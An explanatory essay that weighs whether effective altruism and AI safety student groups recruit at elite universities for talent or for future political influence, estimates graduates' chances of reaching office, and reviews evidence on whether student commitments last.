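# Recruiting elite students for later influence over policy and industry

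## Two reasons to recruit at selective universities

Political, religious and charitable movements have long recruited at selective universities, and organisers give two reasons. First, the students are unusually able, so a movement short of researchers or other skilled workers can find many candidates in one place. Second, the graduates later hold more than their share of senior posts in government, law, finance and business, so a student whom a movement persuades may be running a ministry or a company decades later.

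The talent rationale for recruiting students is that they are likely to be unusually good at research or other skilled work, and the influence rationale is that they are likely to hold powerful positions later. Both lead to the same few campuses, so an organiser can choose where to recruit without deciding between them. The difference matters for later decisions, such as which students to invite or how to tell whether the effort worked.

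Much of the public argument about these reasons comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members debate strategy on a public website, the EA Forum, and a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), supports its student groups. EA donors were also early funders of AI safety, which is work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Dozens of universities now have separate AI safety student groups, which teach members about the risks, give some of them technical training and help them find jobs, including at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

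### What the recruiters say

CEA states the influence rationale about as plainly as anyone. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues, October 2024) describes extra support for student groups at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, UC Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. It uses "top universities" to mean places with "a high concentration of students who become influential leaders, thinkers, and philanthropists". The definition concerns students' later positions and money, not their research ability, except perhaps through the word "thinkers".

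Joris, who ran the team, added a comment that he called a bit messy and not CEA's official position. He wrote that most of the talented people the movement would want are not at these few institutions, and that many altruistic people never get to act on their motives because of poverty or poor schooling. It made him sad that so few people have such outsized opportunities to shape the world. He still backed the programme, because people in certain positions command outsized resources and he thought CEA should take any chance it gets to inspire them. Recruiting for talent at Oxford is consistent with believing that most talent is elsewhere, since the density is higher there, but Joris's closing argument is about the resources that come with position.

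CEA gave talent as the reason for an earlier recruitment drive, the Campus Specialist programme, which ended in 2022. In announcing it, CEA said that more talented, ambitious and altruistic people were needed to work full time on global problems, and claimed that "hundreds of thousands of these people are clustered at the world's top universities". It also roughly estimated their value. Assuming that an engaged graduate creates $2 million of extra value a year for 40 years, and discounting the future at 20 per cent a year, it valued ten such graduates at about $80 million today, before any allowance for what they would have done anyway. This estimate treats each recruit as producing the same value every year, which might be true of a good researcher but not of a future cabinet minister, whose influence would grow with promotion.

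As evidence, the announcement cited a survey by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, of 217 people whom it thought likely to have especially valuable careers. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the impact that the analysis credited to groups of any kind. However, the funder had chosen the respondents by its own judgement, and the survey could not show what equally well-supported groups elsewhere would have produced.

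Organisers of AI safety groups mostly talk about talent. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned CEA's support for these groups as infrastructure for an early "talent pipeline", and thought that, unlike ordinary EA groups, they needed technical training. The mentoring scheme he proposed for organisers later became part of the Pathfinder Fellowship, which, according to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, also helps pay the groups' costs. Kairos (2026), which runs Pathfinder, has since announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work on getting strong talent into AI safety, and reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Chin and Rodskog (2026), whose project Kairos funds, call such groups "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent" in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring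 potential founders*.

The two reasons often appear together. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker whom CEA quoted in the Campus Specialist announcement, knew of nowhere else with "such a density of extremely gifted people (and people who will become very influential)". Gifted people and future power-holders overlap, but it is unclear how much. CEA's method for choosing its universities at the time had the same ambiguity. A staff member explained on the Forum that CEA looked at, among other things, how many politicians, very rich people and prize-winners each university had produced.

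Outsiders also merge the two reasons. The Washington Post's 2023 account of Stanford's AI safety group, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, described colleges as "both a pathway to prestige and a recruiting ground for idealistic talent". It reported that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing people to fight rogue AI. An undergraduate organiser on its fellowship could earn up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 a year to run the group. According to the newspaper, the foundation wanted young people who would "filter into top companies and agitate for change from the inside". That is the influence rationale, though the words are the reporter's. The activities in the article seem closer to the talent rationale. Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford organiser, ran discussion courses that about 100 students had completed, and clubs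 like his trained members in machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups and safety non-profits.

### Where the advice differs

When a workshop has only thirty places, whom the organiser admits depends on the reason for recruiting. An organiser looking for talent picks people who can do the work that the movement is short of. For AI safety that long meant mathematicians and programmers, although Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage had become generalists, the non-technical people who start and run projects. If the aim is influence, the organiser favours future lawyers, student politicians, aspiring civil servants and heirs to fortunes, whether or not they could work on the problem themselves.

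Tests can measure ability, at least roughly, and a recruiter with a good enough test doesn't need the name of a candidate's university to judge it. A 2022 EA Forum post, *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, compared scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, and found that at about 50 colleges at least a quarter of the students had done as well as the median student at Harvard or Princeton. The 75th-percentile score at the University of Maryland, which ranked 59th in the country and admitted 49 per cent of its applicants, was the same as the 25th-percentile score at Harvard.

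One commenter objected that an organiser choosing between campuses needs to know how likely a student at each university is to be very able, which is highest at the most selective ones. The post had mostly discussed the reverse, how likely a very able student is to attend such a university, which is low. Another commenter pointed out that the low figure also matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on campuses at all, rather than on online courses or conferences with their own admissions. The size of a university matters too. Suppose a quarter of the students at a big public university score above some mark, and three quarters do at a private one a quarter of its size. The public university then has a third more students above the mark, but an organiser has to find them among four times as many students.

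The SAT may also set the bar too low. One critic of the post knew about 40 people from olympiad training camps and research contests, and all but one or two had gone to top-ten universities, though these were acquaintances rather than a representative sample. Other readers in the same discussion compiled counts of later achievement and found more spread. Of 32 people who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, over a 20-year period, six took their first degree at a top-ten American university, three at Oxford or Cambridge, and 23 elsewhere.

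None of this does much damage to the influence rationale, because there the credential is partly a cause. A degree from Oxford or Yale opens doors, and so do the friends who come with it. In the notation of probability, with a good test of ability in hand,

P(good research | ability, university) ≈ P(good research | ability),

but

P(high office | ability, university) > P(high office | ability).

The size of that second gap varies with the office. Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders* reports that graduates of public flagship universities outnumber elite-school alumni in many positions of power, especially in state government. Organisers who want talent also have reason to recruit at more universities. Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and their priority list for new groups includes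 Duke, Pennsylvania, Ohio State, Brigham Young and Grinnell.

CEA also defines success differently for its pilot groups. By the academic year 2026–27, it wants each group to produce at least eight new highly engaged people and 50 graduates of an introductory course a year, and to send 15 to 20 members to EA conferences. Early results are good by these measures. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot groups had 36 highly engaged members in 2024 and 84 in 2025, while course graduates rose from 113 to 235. (Its table gives the first increase as 233 per cent, which is the ratio of the two numbers; the increase is 133 per cent.) If ten groups still took part, the 84 members average a little over eight per group, though the target counts only new people.

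Engagement is a reasonable early sign for a talent programme, and it is easy to count how many participants go on to work in the field. Kairos identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. Engagement is a poor guide to influence, and even reaching office would not show that the recruitment had worked, because the strategy depends on the fact that plenty of graduates of these universities reach high positions without a student group's help. To succeed, the recruitment would have to change a decision that someone made in office. The closest measure CEA publishes is a count of recent alumni in "legibly high-impact roles", which it describes as still in development.

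Recruiting for talent also brings benefits sooner. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants would take one to three years to move from its programmes to useful work, and now estimates five to nine months. It had worried that, if transformative AI was close, investment in students would come too late to matter. That worry applies far more strongly to a plan that waits for students to become ministers. Even someone with no view about AI has to discount future benefits somehow. At the 20 per cent annual rate in CEA's old estimate, a benefit that arrives 20 years after graduation is worth about 2.6 per cent of the same benefit today, because 1.2 to the power of 20 is about 38. CEA chose that rate for a calculation about talent, so an advocate of recruiting for influence could fairly reject it, but would then need to propose a lower rate and justify it.

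Recruits may also stop believing. A researcher who drifts away after five years has still produced five years of results, even if she then uses her skills for work the movement dislikes. A future minister has produced nothing by that point, and his value to the movement depends on what he believes when he finally has a decision to make. If his convictions have changed by then, the movement has spent its money advancing the career of someone who no longer shares its aims, or possibly of an opponent. Researchers have tracked how often convictions change over decades.

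A group can recruit openly for talent with little harm, since mathematicians will not mind a poster asking for people who are good at mathematics. But if the poster asked for people who will be powerful one day, ordinary members would gather that they were there to make up the numbers, and rivals and future employers would scrutinise anyone the group had trained. CEA did publish its definition of top universities, so openness is possible. Still, organisers can feel exposed even when they mainly want talent. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Mukobi launched the Stanford group with a blog post that laid out the plan as a tree. A broad group of students was the soil, and the group would "funnel" the most promising of them up the trunk. To guard against "reputational hazards", it would concentrate on students and avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors". A national newspaper quoted the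 plan, and similar plans have since drawn political criticism in Washington.

### A mathematician and a debater

An organiser might have to choose between two students for one place on a programme. The first studies mathematics at a university that admits nearly all applicants. She has proved a new result and does brilliantly on every test the organiser can find. The second studies history at Oxford, gets respectable marks and has just become president of a debating society.

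On the talent rationale, the mathematician clearly gets the place. Her university hardly matters, since a theorem is better evidence of ability than an admissions decision at seventeen. It should bother the organiser that someone who recruited only at Oxford would never have met her. On the influence rationale, the debater gets the place because he already has the credential, the contacts, practice at persuading people and, it seems, a taste for office. The mathematician's gifts would count only so far as they led to a position of power. They might, since a frontier lab can put a strong technical researcher close to important decisions, but she is less likely to reach such a position than he is.

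Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mathematician has a 30 per cent chance of doing useful research within three years and the debater has a 2 per cent chance of holding senior office in 20. Without discounting, his time in office would have to do 15 times as much good as her research for the two to have equal expected value. With a discount of 20 per cent a year, it would have to do about 330 times as much, and if half of such recruits lose their convictions by then, about 670 times. Someone who thinks that one well-placed minister could settle a country's AI policy may accept even that figure. The ranking then depends on that belief and on the 2 per cent estimate, and hardly at all on whether Oxford students are clever.

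The talent ranking can also change with the job. If the movement needs somebody to found and run an organisation, the sort of person Kairos now says is scarce, the debater might be the better choice on talent alone. But no olympiad tests that kind of skill, so recruiters rely on impressions and credentials, and it again becomes hard to tell which reason they are acting on.

### The argument inside the movement

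EA members have made most of the objections themselves. In the discussion under *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, one reader called the movement's obsession with elite universities "sickening", and a Caltech graduate thought the focus was very weird and wasted talent. Others complained that a student's university is a crude guide to ability, because departments differ and a German student has to meet a higher standard to get into Oxford or Harvard than a British or American one. These objections are about how to find able people, and a recruiter who cared only about ability could address them by using better tests and recruiting at more campuses.

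The objections to recruiting future power-holders are more fundamental. One critic on the Forum agreed that elite graduates end up with more power, but rejected this as a basis for recruiting. The critic argued that a movement gives in to an unequal system when it steers people into the positions that system has set out for them, and that it could instead build a more varied community able to think about changing the system. Another objection is that people who have never needed help are badly placed to decide what help others need, and that recruits from ten or twenty similar places are apt to agree with one another. This seems a more serious charge than snobbery, because the movement's central claim is that it works out what does the most good.

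Advocates of recruiting for influence ought to worry most about whom it attracts. Admission to a famous university selects for ambition, and there is no particular reason to think it selects for altruism. A group that says it wants future leaders will appeal to people who want to be leaders, which one Forum commenter thought was sure to destroy what was valuable in the movement. The influence rationale needs recruits to keep their commitments through decades of competing for promotion, but it is likely to attract the people most tempted by promotion. Nobody in these threads measured this effect, so its size is unknown.

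CEA staff have conceded in writing that most people with very impactful careers will come from outside the top universities, but they defend the focus as a way to use a small team's limited time. Joris estimated that the pilot had taken about 20 per cent of his team's time since May 2024, while at least 30 per cent had gone on support for groups more broadly. Another defender replied that widening opportunity for American students is a worthy cause but already has plenty of backers, and that EA groups at less famous universities still get more outside help than most student societies anywhere. Groups may also take less effort to build at famous universities. A former organiser at the University of Mississippi, which has about 20,000 undergraduates, described weeks of fliers, class visits and free pizza for a group that faded after one semester, whereas friends at famous universities had students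 volunteering to help. This is one person's account, and the pandemic began partway through. If the pattern is general, it would favour selective campuses on either rationale.

Another reader of the 2022 post gave the defence that best fits the influence rationale. The reader argued that students at elite universities are largely lucky, and that recruiting them is a judgement about what they could do for others from that position, not about whether they deserve it. They also wanted the movement to make it much clearer that other kinds of people belong in it. This answers the charge of snobbery fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the concern about narrowness, since lucky people who mean well can all overlook the same things, and it doesn't address careerists at all, though those recruited for research may still do it well.

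## How often graduates of selective universities reach power, and when

The case for recruiting elite students for their later influence rests on a count that is easy to repeat. Researchers take a list of powerful people, look up where each one studied, and calculate the share who attended a handful of universities. That share is large in both the United States and Britain, although researchers disagree about which universities to include and what counts as power.

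In the United States, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, studied the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League colleges, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). About 0.8 per cent of Americans who go to college attend one of them. Their former undergraduates made up a quarter of sitting senators, 71 per cent of the Supreme Court justices appointed since 1967, about 12 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives, and five of the twelve presidents since 1961 (42 per cent). Other highly selective colleges had far smaller shares of these posts, even though they enrol many more students.

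Wai, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Successful and Influential Americans Come from a Surprisingly Narrow Range*, used a longer list, of 34 institutions out of roughly 4,000 in the country, and a much broader definition of success. They combined thirty groups of prominent people, some from earlier studies. According to *Employers should drop hiring preferences for elite 34 colleges*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the sample came to about 26,000 people, and over half had attended one of the 34. Graduates of those schools are less than 1 per cent of the population. Wai and colleagues also surveyed 1,810 people and found that the public tends to underestimate the connection between these schools and success. But the combined figure is of limited use to a recruiter who wants influence over policy, because the sample includes bestselling writers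 and Nobel laureates as well as members of Congress.

The British figures are even higher for some posts. *Elitist Britain 2025* (2025), by the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, gives the share of people in each of 46 leading occupations who went to Oxford or Cambridge (together, Oxbridge). Less than 1% of the population did. The table shows some of these figures beside those of Chetty and colleagues.

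| Post | Universities counted | Share who attended |
|---|---|---|
| British senior judges | Oxbridge | 75% |
| US Supreme Court justices appointed since 1967 | Ivy-Plus | 71% |
| British permanent secretaries | Oxbridge | 66% |
| British diplomats | Oxbridge | 44% |
| British cabinet, 2025 | Oxbridge | 39% |
| British junior ministers, 2025 | Oxbridge | 27% |
| US senators | Ivy-Plus | 25% |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | Ivy-Plus | 12% |

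The Oxbridge share of permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head government departments, rose by ten percentage points between 2019 and 2025, while the share across all the leading occupations fell from 24 to 21 per cent. Among politicians, the share depends partly on who won the last election. Keir Starmer's cabinet, the one in the table, had far fewer members from private schools than any before it, yet 39 per cent had been to Oxbridge, compared with 56 per cent of the opposition's shadow cabinet. The present prime minister, Andy Burnham, studied English at Cambridge, as the university's *Where will English take you?* tells prospective students.

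The pattern is much weaker in American state government. Education Next found that the leaders of state legislatures were seven times as likely to have attended a public flagship university as an Ivy-Plus college. In 22 states, no state supreme court justice had attended an Ivy-Plus college. A movement that cares about state law would therefore do better recruiting at a public flagship such as the University of Georgia than the national figures suggest.

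The national pattern lasts partly because people in power choose their successors. Smarick's Manhattan Institute report, *Changing the Choosers*, found that Supreme Court justices who had attended Ivy-Plus colleges were much more likely to hire clerks who had also attended them. If that is typical, students now at these colleges will benefit for some time, because many of the people who will promote them already hold their positions.

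### From a share of senators to a student's chances

These figures measure the share of people in power who attended selective universities. A recruiter needs to know how likely a student at one of those universities is to reach power, which the figures don't show. People easily confuse the two, and conclude from "a quarter of senators went to these colleges" that Ivy-Plus students often become senators.

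Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability round, shows how far apart the two can be. Let S mean that a college student becomes a senator and I that the student attends an Ivy-Plus college. Then

P(S | I) = P(I | S) × P(S) / P(I),

where P(S | I) is the chance of S given I. Two of the inputs come straight from Chetty and colleagues: P(I | S) is 0.25, and P(I) is 0.008.

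P(S), the chance that an average college student becomes a senator, takes a little more work. The Senate has 100 seats. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the EA movement, puts the average stay in Congress at 12 years in *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015). If that holds for the Senate, about 8.3 new senators arrive each year. An average Ivy-Plus college takes 1,650 first-year students, so the twelve together take 19,800. If they are 0.8 per cent of all new college students, the total is about 2.5 million, and P(S) is 8.3 divided by 2.5 million, or roughly 1 in 300,000. So

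P(S | I) ≈ 0.25 × (1 / 300,000) / 0.008 ≈ 1 / 9,500.

An Ivy-Plus student is about 31 times as likely to become a senator as the average college student (0.25 divided by 0.008), and 41 times as likely as a student at any other college. The Sutton Trust similarly estimates that people who went from private school to Oxbridge are around 38 times as likely as average to join the elite. But an Ivy-Plus student's absolute chance of becoming a senator is still small, and more than 9,000 in every 9,500 will never sit in the Senate or come close to doing so.

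If a movement had ten groups at these colleges and each met CEA's target of eight newly engaged members, it would recruit 80 students a year. If those recruits were typical of their classmates, each year's intake would include about 0.008 future senators (80/9,500), so the movement would have to recruit for nearly 120 years to expect one.

The inputs are rough. Today's senators were students decades ago, when the colleges may have been smaller, and senators may stay longer than members of Congress in general, which would mean fewer openings. Foreign students also make up part of each class and seldom become senators. These corrections might change the answer by a factor of two in either direction, but a movement would be in much the same position whether it expected one senator every 60 years or every 120.

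### Posts with more openings

The result is very different for less senior jobs. 80,000 Hours counted about 15,000 politically oriented congressional staff and assumed that each stays about five years. That makes 3,000 openings a year, 360 times as many as for Senate seats.

To repeat the calculation for staffers, we need the share who went to Ivy-Plus colleges. Neither source gives it, so we try three values. If Ivy-Plus students have no advantage, they get 0.8 per cent of the openings, or 24 jobs a year. Each student's chance is then 1 in 825, and the movement's 80 recruits a year would produce about one staffer every ten years. If the share is 5 per cent, the chance is 1 in 132 and each intake yields 0.6 staffers. If Ivy-Plus graduates are as common among staffers as among senators, the chance is about 1 in 26 and each intake yields three. Even on the least favourable assumption, the movement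 would get more than eleven staffers for every senator.

These averages also include students who never thought of applying. A student group can encourage its members to apply for staff jobs, help them with the applications and introduce them to people already working there. If ten of its recruits took such jobs every year, they would fill a third of one per cent of the openings, whereas fewer than ten new senators arrive in an average year. Effort and good advice can therefore greatly increase the number of recruits who become staffers before the number of openings limits it. The same is true of junior jobs in government agencies, where openings are also frequent.

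Staff jobs also lead to higher office. 80,000 Hours found that 102 of the 535 members of Congress had once been congressional staffers. It estimated that about 100,000 current and former staffers were aged 40 to 75, the ages at which people mostly serve in Congress, so about one in 1,000 of them was a member then. Membership turns over about three times over those 35 years, so a staffer's lifetime chance of becoming a member came to about 1 in 330.

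### The odds for students who try

Most students at famous universities don't want to run for office, so the average understates the chances of those who do. 80,000 Hours used the same method as for staffers to estimate that a Harvard Law School graduate has a 1 in 375 chance of entering Congress at some point. Its contacts at the school guessed that only one student in 30 to 50 would seriously consider running. If everyone who enters Congress comes from that group, between 1 in 12 and 1 in 8 of the group succeed.

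Knowing that a Harvard law student wants to run for Congress multiplies her estimated chance of being elected by 30 to 50, though this estimate rests on a guess by a few acquaintances. An Ivy-Plus education multiplies a college student's chance of reaching the Senate by about as much. If the same multiplier applied to undergraduates, and all 80 of the movement's recruits were seriously interested in running, the movement could expect a senator every two and a half to four years. But these figures imply that only about 400 to 660 such students enter the twelve colleges each year, so the movement would have to find them and win over between an eighth and a fifth of them.

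Carl Shulman (2012), an early researcher at 80,000 Hours, estimated an Oxford graduate's chance of becoming a member of Parliament (MP) in *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* He estimated that about 3,100 living Britons, or 1 in 20,000, had been, were or would become MPs. With about 750,000 births a year, that is about 37 future MPs per birth year. Oxford had educated 102 of the 608 MPs whose universities were known, roughly a sixth, so about six future MPs should graduate from Oxford each year. Oxford awarded about 3,100 undergraduate degrees a year, so each graduate's chance was around 1 in 500.

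Students of philosophy, politics and economics (PPE), a course popular with aspiring politicians, were about four times as likely to become MPs, at 1 in 125. If the movement recruited all 80 of its students at Oxford, it could expect an MP every six years, or one about every 19 months if they all took PPE. The odds of becoming an MP are much better than those of becoming a senator because Britain has 650 MPs for a much smaller population.

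To better estimate the odds for students who want office, Shulman followed up 22 past student presidents, starting in 1974. Eleven had led the Oxford Union, a debating society, and eleven the student union. Ten of the 22 had gone into politics in some form, including four who had become MPs. He could not trace several of the others. Assuming that half of the missing had tried and failed, he estimated that about one in three who tried became MPs. He thought a student president might have a 1 in 300 to 1 in 500 chance of becoming prime minister.

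The estimate rests on only four MPs and applies only to ex-Presidents "if they try". When 80,000 Hours presented the work in a talk at Oxford, the student newspaper left out that condition in its headline, *Oxford Union ex-Presidents have 1 in 3 chance of being an MP*. In the whole sample, 4 of 22 people became MPs, or about 1 in 5.

Shulman also predicted that Oxbridge would supply between one and two thirds of prime ministers over the next few decades. That looks low so far, though only six people have entered the office since Shulman wrote, which is again a small sample. All of them were Oxbridge undergraduates except Starmer, who took his first degree at Leeds. Over a longer period, Birkbeck, a college of the University of London, counts 13 Oxford graduates among the 17 prime ministers from the end of Churchill's wartime government to Starmer.

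### Whether the university is the cause

Economists have long argued over how much of this success the universities produce. *Harvard will never be an engine of social mobility*, an article in the politics newsletter Slow Boring, argues that Ivy-Plus graduates do well mainly because they had much higher test scores to begin with, and that the college itself has a modest effect. It cites research by Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger, who compared graduates of selective colleges with people who had turned down a more selective college for a less selective one.

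Chetty and colleagues compared students whom an Ivy-Plus college admitted from its waiting list with others it rejected from the list. Other Ivy-Plus colleges did not favour the admitted students, as they should have if those students were more promising. The final choices seem to have depended on accidents, such as which instrument the orchestra was short of, so any later difference between the two groups probably came from the college. In the latest version of the paper, Chetty and colleagues estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by 50 per cent. It also nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm. In the working paper they had found little effect on average earnings, which fits Dale and Krueger's results,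 so the colleges seem to matter mostly for reaching the very top.

For government the evidence is less direct, because it covers early jobs rather than political office. The 2023 working paper looked at whether students, at 25, had jobs at prestigious firms in occupations that members of Congress often held earlier in life. About 5.5 per cent of Ivy-Plus students had such a job, against an estimated 0.9 per cent if the same students had gone to a flagship. The margin of error is wide.

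A recruiter mostly doesn't need to know whether Yale causes its graduates' success or just admits people who would have succeeded anyway. It is enough that attending Yale predicts success. The cause would matter to a movement considering whether to help its existing supporters get into Yale, because the benefit would then depend on what Yale does for its students.

The prediction has to hold for the students who join. The averages cover everyone at these colleges, including future politicians who are active in the college Republicans or Democrats and would never take a discussion course on AI risk. Students who do take one may be less interested in office than their classmates. Recruitment can also raise or lower a student's odds of reaching office. If a group persuades a would-be senator that machine-learning research is more important, the movement may gain a good researcher but loses its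 chance of a senator.

### What a recruit's influence is worth

The chance of reaching a post is only one part of the calculation. The whole argument for recruiting future leaders fits into one formula for the expected influence of a recruit:

E = Σᵢ (pᵢ × rᵢ × dᵢ × vᵢ) − C.

Σ sums over every post i that the recruit might hold. For each post, p is the chance of reaching it, r is retention, d is the counterfactual difference and v is the post's value when the recruit reaches it. C is the cost of recruiting plus any harm to the movement's reputation.

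Retention is the chance that someone who has reached the post still holds and acts on the commitment. It may well be lower than for recruits in general if people have to compromise to rise. The counterfactual difference is how far the use of the post differs from what would have happened without the recruitment, as a fraction of the post's value, and it can be negative. Because the terms multiply, a movement that does very well on three of them still gains nothing if the fourth is zero. This is also why some movements prefer to train people already in post, for whom p is close to one.

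Supporters of political careers usually point to v. 80,000 Hours divided an American federal budget of $4 trillion among the 535 members of Congress, which gives about $7.5 billion each a year. It supposed, for the sake of argument, that members can redirect a tenth of that. Each would then move $750 million a year, and a 1 in 100 chance of a seat would be worth $7.5 million for each year in office. In *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, Paul Christiano (2014) made a similar estimate for Britain. He thought that a PPE graduate who aimed at politics could expect to influence £150 million of government spending, after allowing for the constraints that voters and other politicians impose. But this influence does good only to the extent that the money goes somewhere better than it otherwise would have, which depends on d.

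Sources disagree sharply about how much difference a recruit makes. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* tells readers that they have a good chance of being better officials than whoever they would replace. This claim is flattering and hard to test. If Smarick is right about how the powerful choose people, a recruit who gets a job will often have beaten someone from a similar college who holds similar views on most questions. The recruit would then make a difference only on the few matters where the movement's ideas are distinctive.

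*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, an EA Forum post that followed Carrick Flynn's unsuccessful campaign for Congress, takes a much more hostile view. It argues that electing members of the movement would be somewhere between neutral and harmful, and that influencing officials outside the movement would do more good. This was a reply to Flynn's supporters, who had argued that even a chance of less than 1 per cent was worth taking, because one member of Congress who put pandemic prevention first might help to pass a plan worth trillions of dollars. If d is negative, a powerful position only makes the harm larger, so an enormous v doesn't justify recruiting until someone has shown that d is above zero.

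The formula also helps to compare posts. Under the middle assumption for congressional staff, a 5 per cent Ivy-Plus share, the movement's recruits are 72 times as likely to become staffers as senators, if retention and the counterfactual difference are the same for both posts. Potential senators therefore add more to the total than potential staffers only if a Senate career is worth more than 72 staff careers. It might be, since staffers advise but do not vote. This comparison does not yet account for how long it takes to reach each post.

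### How long it takes

A student who joins a group at 20 can be working in a congressional office at 23, but reaching the Senate takes much longer. 80,000 Hours treats 40 to 75 as the relevant ages for members of Congress, and Shulman gave the average age of sitting MPs as 50, though many had entered Parliament some years earlier.

The wait for office varied widely among the Oxford presidents in Shulman's sample. Matthew Taylor went to work for an MP after graduating, and when the MP died, Taylor won his seat, two years after leaving the student union. A movement can't plan on that kind of luck. John Grogan stood repeatedly and was elected after 15 years. Damian Green spent 15 years mostly in news, lost his first election, won a seat in 1997 and became immigration minister in 2010.

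If the staffer starts at 23 and the senator at 45, a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, far below the 20 per cent in CEA's old estimate, cuts the present value of the Senate seat to about a third. The seat then has to be worth about 210 staff careers instead of 72, and more still if the senator's convictions are more likely to have faded after 25 years than the staffer's after three.

A constant discount rate suits causes that change slowly, such as poverty or prison reform. For a movement concerned with AI, the value of a recruit reaching a powerful post may instead drop suddenly, at an unknown date, once the most important decisions about advanced AI have been made. A student who is 20 in 2026 will not turn 45 until 2051, which may be after that date.

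Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work differ by decades. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", when the student will be 26. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The student will then be 44 and perhaps preparing a first campaign for the Senate. The Senate route is therefore about two decades too slow on the Metaculus forecast and roughly on time on the experts' forecast, while a student who becomes a staffer would be in place before either date.

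### If AI arrives soon

Some organisers have already concluded that student groups should change their strategy. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, an advice post from early 2025, starts from the forecasts of two respected researchers. In late 2023, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was 13 years until AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. By January 2025, she thought progress on longer tasks was almost twice as fast as she had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027. He gave a 38 per cent probability to 2025 and 2026 together, 38 per cent to the following nine years, and 24 per cent to later dates or never.

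Removing 2025 and 2026 from Kokotajlo's old forecast, since the first has passed and the second is nearly over, and rescaling the rest gives a 61 per cent chance of arrival by the end of 2035. His current views may differ. A student recruited this autumn at 20 will be 29 by then, and almost nobody is a senator or a minister at that age.

The post's main argument is that efforts to train more AI safety researchers have a deadline, because once AI can do nearly all remote work, it will also do safety research and make human researchers largely obsolete. The post advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, to run selective training courses, and to approach professors. It also advises organisers who do good research to protect their time for it, because the best careers to come out of these groups have often been those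 of the organisers.

The argument applies only partly to future politicians. A legislature might still pass laws after AI has replaced most office workers, and its decisions about who controls the new systems could matter more than anything a senator votes on today. Someone who expects that can still see a reason to recruit people who will be in office in 2051. But those who fear AI most tend to think the dangerous period will come before or soon after such systems first appear, so a politician who takes office 15 years later is of little use to them.

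For people who hold that view, the post suggests a quicker route to influence. Technically skilled students who cannot contribute to safety research within three years could turn to AI governance, which the post describes as neglected and easy to learn because so little AI regulation existed. It also recommends reaching out to graduate students of public policy and replying to official requests for comment, which any student can do before getting a job. The post warns that groups with money from Open Philanthropy were not allowed to lobby.

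One commenter thought the post overrated graduate students, because people with little experience in AI safety had often done some of the field's best work, and undergraduates might look more promising even over two years. This argument was about talent, and no one in the discussion claimed that undergraduates would reach high office quickly. Another commenter had started an AI safety club at college and wished they had spent much of that time building skills for direct work.

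The post advised every group to document how it operates and to train successors early, partly because capable new students arrive each year and partly because the forecasts might be wrong. It did not tell organisers to give up on younger students altogether.

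## Whether commitments formed at university last: Bennington College and Freedom Summer

The formula for expected influence requires an estimate of retention over 20 years or more, and EA is too young to provide one. But researchers followed two groups of American students for decades: women who attended Bennington College in the 1930s, and young people who applied to do civil rights work in Mississippi in 1964.

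### Bennington in the 1930s

In 1934 Theodore Newcomb, a social psychologist, took a job at Bennington, a new, experimental women's college in rural Vermont. Most of the students came from rich, conservative families, hardly any of their teachers were conservative, and the country was deep in the Depression. Newcomb saw a natural experiment in how people change their minds, according to *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, a memoir by his colleague Philip Converse.

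Newcomb asked every student at the college between 1935 and 1938 to take part. He scored their answers on a scale of political and economic progressivism, built from statements about New Deal issues such as public relief and the rights of organised labour. In *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan*, Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb (1991) report that women tended to become more liberal the longer they stayed, whatever year they entered, especially on domestic questions. This happened among students of science and music as well as social science, so the courses can't have been the whole cause.

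Newcomb attributed the change to the college becoming the students' reference group, the group whose norms a person adopts as her own. Liberal views were associated with independence from one's parents and with status on campus. The students who changed most were those most involved in college life and most respected by their classmates. However, about 60 per cent of the women with conservative parents stayed Republican, while about 90 per cent of those from liberal families stayed liberal.

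Around 1960 Newcomb went back to the same women, by then middle-aged. Converse calls the stability of their views impressive, and it was as clear among women the college had converted as among those who had arrived liberal. That is encouraging for a group that recruits students, since most of its members are converts. Newcomb and his co-authors attributed much of the stability to the women's husbands and friends. Women who left college as liberals tended to choose people who shared their politics and then supported their views. In the 1980s Newcomb and Duane Alwin interviewed the women again. The women were around retirement age and still more liberal, on average, than other college-educated women of their generation.

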